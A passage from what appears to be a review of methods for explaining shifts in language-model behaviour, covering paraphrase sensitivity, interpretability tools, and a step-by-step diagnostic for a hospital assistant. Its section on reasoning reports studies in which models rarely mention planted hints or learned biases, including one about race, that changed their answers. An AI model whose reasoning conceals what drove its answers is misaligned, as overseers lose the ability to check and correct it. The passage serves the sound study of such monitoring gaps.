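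Wording had its largest effect on agents. Libert and colleagues put nine models through three scenarios, such as a chemical leak that the agent may stop only with a manager's approval. They crossed five paraphrases with five levels of stakes and ran each combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. To remove sampling noise, they subtracted the variance that chance alone would produce:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{100}\right)$$

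Here $s^2$ is the observed variance between paraphrases and $\bar{p}$ is their average rate. The largest gap between paraphrases with the same stakes was 99 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Chance can't explain such gaps, since the standard error of a rate over 100 runs is at most 5 points.

Other studies find much more stability. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording changed models' value scores by about 2% on decision tasks and 9% on a questionnaire, and temperature had no significant effect. These scores are for whole values, so opposite changes in individual decisions could have cancelled out. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked for three answers to each of 100 moral scenarios, and the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of them, depending on the model and its reasoning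 setting. Three answers are too few to reveal rare changes, but the odds for most of these verdicts were evidently not close to 50/50.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Huang found that the answer format had its largest effect on dilemmas where a model rated both options about equally, and almost none where it rated one clearly higher. A researcher who tests a model only on the second kind of question will find that almost nothing changes its answers. Studies would be easier to compare if researchers reported the size of the effect separately for close and clear questions.

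Differences between models are just as easy to misinterpret. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes 81% to 90% of the variance between models on five personality traits to response bias, a general tendency to favour certain answers regardless of what the item measures. Among people, response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance.

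### What each method can establish

| Method | Stage it examines | Access it needs | What a positive result shows | Usual false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | System prompt | Full input and the ability to rerun it | The behaviour depends on the line in this setting | The line causes the behaviour by itself |
| Controlled change of format | User message, template or readout | Ability to send requests and choose the scoring | The measured answer depends on the format | The model has no stable leaning |
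| Repeated sampling | Decoding | Many calls at fixed settings | How often each answer occurs | An answer that never appeared has no chance of appearing |
| Linear probe | Activations | Activations and labelled examples | A simple classifier can read the information there | The model uses the information |
| Similarity measure | Activations in two runs | Activations from both runs | The runs differ in the way the measure detects | A small difference can't matter to the answer |
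| Steering | Activations at a chosen layer | Ability to change activations | Adding the vector is enough to change the answer | The model normally uses that direction |
| Activation patching | Activations copied between runs | Two matched runs and the ability to change activations | The copied activations are enough to change the output | That layer created the difference |

The last four methods can help to identify an entry stage only when the researcher compares runs that differ at one stage.

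Combining several internal methods can still leave a component's role unclear. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, removing a small set of heads damaged Qwen's ability to add and subtract times. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and a classifier could read task information from the selected heads. Yet when Quirke moved the leading head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the model did not switch to addition. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.21, compared with 1.34 in a control where both prompts required the same operation. The activation therefore seemed to carry general context rather than an instruction to add.

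Quirke's full transfer test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, none of them about values, so a portable instruction could exist elsewhere. Still, a researcher who patches activations from a prompt requesting security should copy the control by also patching from a differently worded prompt with the same values as the target.

Steering results can mislead in a similar way. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined a small Llama model that failed to recognise contradictions. When they applied a steering vector only to the contradictions, the model got all of them right. When they applied the same vector to valid inferences, the model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had made the model more likely to answer "contradiction", whatever the question.

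A vector for security could mislead the hospital in the same way. If every test question asks whether the nurse should report someone, the cautious answer is always "Yes", and a vector that only makes "Yes" more likely will appear to increase concern for security. Half of the questions should therefore have "No" as the cautious answer, for example by asking whether the nurse may share a password.

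### The model's own reasoning as evidence

Reading the assistant's reasoning is quicker than any of these tests, but the reasoning is unreliable evidence of what changed an answer. In a common test, researchers insert a hint such as "the answer is C", find cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing a rate under 20% for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

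Silence is therefore weak evidence that a factor had no effect. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that the line about patient safety changed an answer, and that the assistant mentions the line in 25% of the cases where it has an effect and never otherwise. If the reasoning does not mention the line, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

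Reading more answers helps less than this suggests, because a model may consistently omit some kinds of influence.

Planted hints may also be easier to mention than the influences that matter in practice. *Lie to Me* (2026) cautions that acknowledging a hint is only part of faithful reasoning, and that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a reasoning model and a standard model each had three biases that affected its loan decisions but that it rarely mentioned, including one about race or ethnicity. Reasoning models are better than standard ones at acknowledging planted hints, but this small comparison gives no sign that the advantage extends to biases learned in training.

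The reasoning can also stay almost the same when the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning texts on the same question. Pairs that reached opposite answers were, on average, 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

When the provider shows the model's reasoning, the hospital can read it as well as the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes earlier work that found the two acknowledge a hint at different rates, and it predicts that when only one of them does, it is usually the reasoning. If the assistant's reasoning mentions the line about patient safety, that line is a good candidate for a deletion test. The hospital can also test the reasoning as a separate stage by inserting a mistake into it and checking whether the answer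 follows the mistake, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* does.

Methods that examine a model's internals do not yet make up for what its reasoning omits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations of a model's behaviour against experiments that change the input. It found that interpretability tools brought no improvement for Qwen3-8B, even with reasoning switched on.

### An order of tests for an unexplained shift

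Suppose the hospital notices that its assistant recommends reporting less often than last month, and nobody knows why. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests and leave the model's internals until last:

1. **Rescore the saved answers.** Give last month's answers and this month's to the same grader, in random order and without dates. If the difference disappears, the scoring changed and the assistant may not have.
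2. **Rerun both complete configurations.** Send the same messages to last month's setup and the current one, with a few hundred answers from each. If only the current setup shows the shift, something in the configuration is responsible. If both show it, the provider may have changed the model, and Huang documents one case of changed behaviour under an unchanged model name. If neither shows it, the original difference probably came from chance or from what users were asking.
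3. **Swap one setting at a time, in both directions.** Add each new setting to the old configuration, then remove each one from the new configuration. The settings include the system prompt, template, temperature, token cut-off, answer format and model version. A setting that matters in only one direction probably interacts with another or duplicates its effect.
4. **Cross the settings that matter.** Test them in every combination, with several wordings of the question and enough answers to estimate the interaction.
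5. **Compare training checkpoints.** If the model version is responsible and its developer has published intermediate versions, run the same questions on the versions before and after each training step.
6. **Examine the activations.** Use a probe or similarity measure to find where the two conditions diverge, then patch activations between them to test whether that difference affects the answer.

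The hospital can stop once it can produce and remove the shift at will, which will often happen by the third or fourth step. The last two steps need access that few users of commercial models have.
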